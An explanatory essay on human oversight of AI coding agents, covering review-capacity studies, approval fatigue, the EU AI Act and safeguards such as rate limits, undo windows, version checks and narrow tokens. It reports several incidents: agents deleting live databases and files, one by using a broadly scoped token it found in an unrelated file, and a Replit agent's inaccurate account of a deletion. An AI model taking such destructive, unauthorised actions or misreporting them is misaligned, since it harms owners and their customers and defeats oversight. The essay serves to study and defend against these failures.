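Repairing the directory took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but dealing with the consequences took almost 12 hours more. While the database was unreachable, the servers' leases, which are short-term assignments that a management program has to keep renewing, ran out. When the database came back, so many leases needed renewal that the renewals timed out before the program could finish them, and the failed attempts went back into the queue. If such a program can handle 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes, it can clear a queue of 10,000 in time. With 50,000 waiting, most requests expire before their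 turn, so the program makes almost no progress even at full capacity.

Unlike the trading races, which the faster party won, here the slower program did the damage because it wrote last. An AI agent can cause the same problem if it reads a file, works on it for twenty minutes and then saves its version over any changes others made in the meantime.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives PocketOS's account, written about 30 hours later. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data.

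The agent, the coding tool Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token, which works like a password for programs. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete the live data. The agent did so with one command, which took nine seconds.

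Crane alerted Railway's executives within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, they still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning rental firms faced customers whose bookings they could not find. Railway eventually recovered everything. In the loss formula, the time to notice was short, and most of the harm came from the wait for recovery.

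When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But Crane's project did have written rules against running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. These rules were only instructions to the model, and no program enforced them.

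Fortune (2026) reports a similar case in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, a coding agent, when the agent erased the live site. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish the real parts from those that were safe to delete. Grigorev's own account, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, reports that the automatic backups also disappeared. Recovering two and a half years of course data took about 24 hours with AWS's help.

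An agent's report of the damage can also be wrong. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a user's database. The user told Fortune (2025) that if he had known then what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion and found that it was wrong.

These cases don't show how often agents delete live data, because people write about disasters, not uneventful days. Engineers deleted databases by mistake long before they had AI agents, but an agent can do it very quickly and while nobody is looking. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

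### Twice as many changes to review

Most changes that coding agents produce do no such damage, but somebody has to find the ones that might. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double their number of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

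The company reached the target after ten months. Each active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of them. Each developer's own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these shares to 100 changes in early 2025 and the corresponding 310 in the later period.

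| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |

This is a review gap, although the company avoided a huge backlog by letting more changes through without human review. AI reviewers covered 84 per cent of changes by the end, up from 19 per cent. Careful human review remained slow. Among changes that received a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge and 114 at its peak.

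The study found no sign that the extra changes did harm. The share of changes that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. One could conclude that much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. Even before the surge, reviewers approved half of all changes without comment, and they may know which ones are safe to approve that way.

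But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and fewer people were now reading the code. A security hole may stay hidden for a year, and the mismatch in CrowdStrike's update went unnoticed for five months. He and his colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

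In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of the process. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows their estimates of how much output rises once a developer uses every kind of AI coding tool.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
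| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do between the stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing launches. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight at one stage, the standard formula is

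output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Doubling only the AI's work raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited AI work raises it by no more than 26 per cent. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

The pattern fits a review gap but doesn't prove one. A release bundles many changes, so a developer might put 28 changes into a release that used to have ten. Testing, marketing or a lack of customers could also hold releases back, and total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four app stores the researchers checked. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software directly. The 30 per cent rise in releases should therefore be compared with the 140 per cent rise in commits without those agents, not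 the 180 per cent rise with them, though the gap is still wide.

### What approving every action would take

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each request takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes one person 50 minutes of every hour. Clicking "yes" without reading takes perhaps two seconds per request, or about seven minutes an hour. A person in charge of ten agents has to approve requests without reading them, turn the prompts off, or hire nine more people to review them.

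People also come to see reading requests as a waste of time. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reads all 1,600 requests in an eight-hour day finds only one or two harmful ones. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several fields and describes the same habits in each. Hospital staff who get too many warnings respond less to the important ones, and people approve fluent, confident AI output without checking it. Fuller explanations can make this worse because they give busy people more to read.

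At the software company, the share of human-reviewed changes approved without a comment rose from about 56 to 69 per cent. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without a comment, so these figures only set an upper limit on how often they approved changes without reading them.

Even a person who reads approval requests carefully can approve a destructive command. The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a prompt that displayed the command would not have revealed that the volume held live data. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would work well for database deletions, which people rarely need, provided the message explains what will be deleted. But if owners received 200 such messages an hour, they would soon stop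 reading them.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and interrupt it, for instance with a stop button.

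Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider these rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also note that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. The high-risk category mainly covers safety components of regulated products and uses in eight areas, including education and the courts. An agent that tidies up a rental company's software would probably fall outside it.

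The criticism is fair for the stop button, which would have been useless against a nine-second deletion. But Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A company could reasonably argue that this allows automatic limits, as long as people set them, can see when an agent reaches one and can intervene.

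### Overseeing limits, samples and exceptions

There is a strong case against having people approve each action an AI agent takes, and central bankers have reached the same view about agents in finance. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that one failure to expect when agents interact is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. But people can also oversee agents by setting limits, checking samples and deciding exceptional cases.

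Requiring approval only for exceptional actions is the easiest policy to defend. If one action in 400 deletes live data, spends money or contacts someone outside the company, the agent's 1,600 daily actions produce four requests. A person who spends ten minutes on each needs 40 minutes a day, less than it takes to approve every action from a single hour. The weak point is the rule that selects the exceptions. A program must apply it based on what an action does rather than what the agent reports. The PocketOS agent's task, for example, was supposed to affect only the test environment, but its actions went further.

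Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions shows whether it regularly makes a certain kind of mistake. If 1 per cent of its actions are faulty, reading 300 chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. At 15 seconds each, that takes 75 minutes, however many actions the agent has taken. But if a single action among 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including it, and the reviewer would see it only after it had happened.

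Single disasters therefore call for limits that a machine enforces before each action. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the law. Courts decide who is responsible long after an agent has acted, so Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to a responsible person or company and having software check its actions against contracts and laws as it acts. This would help trace an agent to its owner, but the system is untested, and they list it as needing empirical validation. Whoever writes a rule also has to foresee the situation it should cover. Crane's rules forbade destructive commands, but the trouble started with a token that he didn't know was dangerous.

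### Speed limits and undo

With a cap of 100 deletions a minute, deleting those 48,000 files would have taken eight hours. An owner who noticed after ten minutes would have lost about 1,000. The same cap would not have protected PocketOS, where a single command deleted everything. A useful speed governor has to measure the effect of an action, such as the amount of data deleted, because an agent that cannot delete files one by one may find a command that deletes the whole folder.

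After its outage, AWS decided to add a limit of this kind to a safeguard that removes servers when they fail a health check. The safeguard had been removing many healthy servers that had not yet received their network settings. The new limit restricts how much capacity the safeguard can remove from a single load balancer, a program that distributes traffic among servers. AWS also planned to slow incoming work according to the length of the queue. But such limits can also disrupt service. The restrictions that helped AWS recover turned away some customers' requests for new servers for hours after the servers' leases had been restored.

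Being able to undo an action is more valuable than a cap when one action can do all the damage. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the owner changed their mind, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted them at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour wait to that interface. If the wait had been in place, Crane could have reversed the deletion as soon as he noticed it, within ten minutes.

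That protection depends on three conditions:

- Somebody has to notice before the wait ends. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but a wrong figure in one customer's record might go unnoticed for months.
- The agent must not be able to cut the wait short or delete the spare copy. Grigorev lost his automatic backups together with the data.
- Others must not have built too much on the change. If a rental firm takes 30 bookings an hour and restores its old database after four hours, it has to merge 120 new bookings by hand.

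PocketOS ran into the last of these problems when it restored its old backup. Newer customers were no longer in its records, but the payment company kept billing them.

Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be undone. Others can be undone only with outside help. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation controls every agent, systems that several organisations share, and the open internet. In the first kind, the organisation can stop and reverse its agents' actions by itself. PocketOS controlled its agent but not the storage, so its recovery depended on Railway.

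### Locks and version checks

Unlike undo, a version check at the right moment could have prevented the AWS outage from starting. Before it started working, the slow Enactor checked whether its plan was newer than the current one, but it did not check again when it wrote to the directory. A safer instruction combines the check and the change: "Install plan 101 only if the plan in place is older." The directory would have rejected this instruction if it had already reached plan 140. The clean-up program needed a similar check that a plan was no longer in use before deleting it.

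A lock instead lets only one program change a record at a time. If that program crashes, the others have to wait, so locks usually expire. But a slow program may keep working after its lock expires, while another program is already changing the same record, so the version check is still necessary.

Version checks can put people at a disadvantage, though. Suppose AI agents change a shared file six times an hour at random moments, and each change forces anyone else editing the file to start again. An agent that needs one minute for its edit will succeed 90 per cent of the time, but a person who needs half an hour will succeed 5 per cent of the time. Software for managing code reduces this problem by automatically merging changes that affect different lines. Where that isn't possible, a person could reserve the file for an hour, which delays the agents but lets the person finish.

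### Narrow permissions

The simplest protection for PocketOS would have been a token that could only manage web addresses. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane writes that every token had full power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project, or even to its test environment, but admits that Railway's website did not make this option obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to one project would have protected Crane's other projects, but Abdelwahab does not mention a token that could change web addresses without also allowing deletions.

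A narrow permission works at any speed, even when nobody is awake, but it fails when people find it inconvenient. If an agent stops five times a day because it lacks access, its owner will be tempted to grant access to everything. An agent can also pick up broader permissions than its owner intended, as this one did by searching files. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens that they do not have to store on the computer.

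An agent with a fixed set of tools can still do harm if it uses a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the fixed set means an agent using this connection cannot go rogue. Restricting the agent to test data would limit the damage more reliably than restricting the number of tools.

### AI that reviews AI

AI reviewers are the only alternative here that reads code as fast as coding agents write it. How much they help depends on whether they miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer that finds 80 per cent of these leaves ten. One that runs on the same model as the coding agent and shares most of its blind spots might find only 20 per cent and leave 40, and a second copy of it would probably find few of those.

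Switching to another company's model may not help much either, since capable models from different companies made similar errors in the trading experiments. A different kind of check, such as running the program to see whether it works, is more promising. But tests miss faults too, and people rejected more than a third of the AI-written security patches that had passed automatic checks.

He et al. note that research on how well AI reviewers perform is just beginning. A company can test its own AI reviewer by adding known faults to a copy of its code and counting how many the reviewer finds. It can also have people reread a random sample of approved changes. If they find six faulty changes in a sample of 200, about 150 of every 5,000 approved changes are probably faulty. Few companies could reread all 5,000, but they can reread every change to code that handles payments or passwords.
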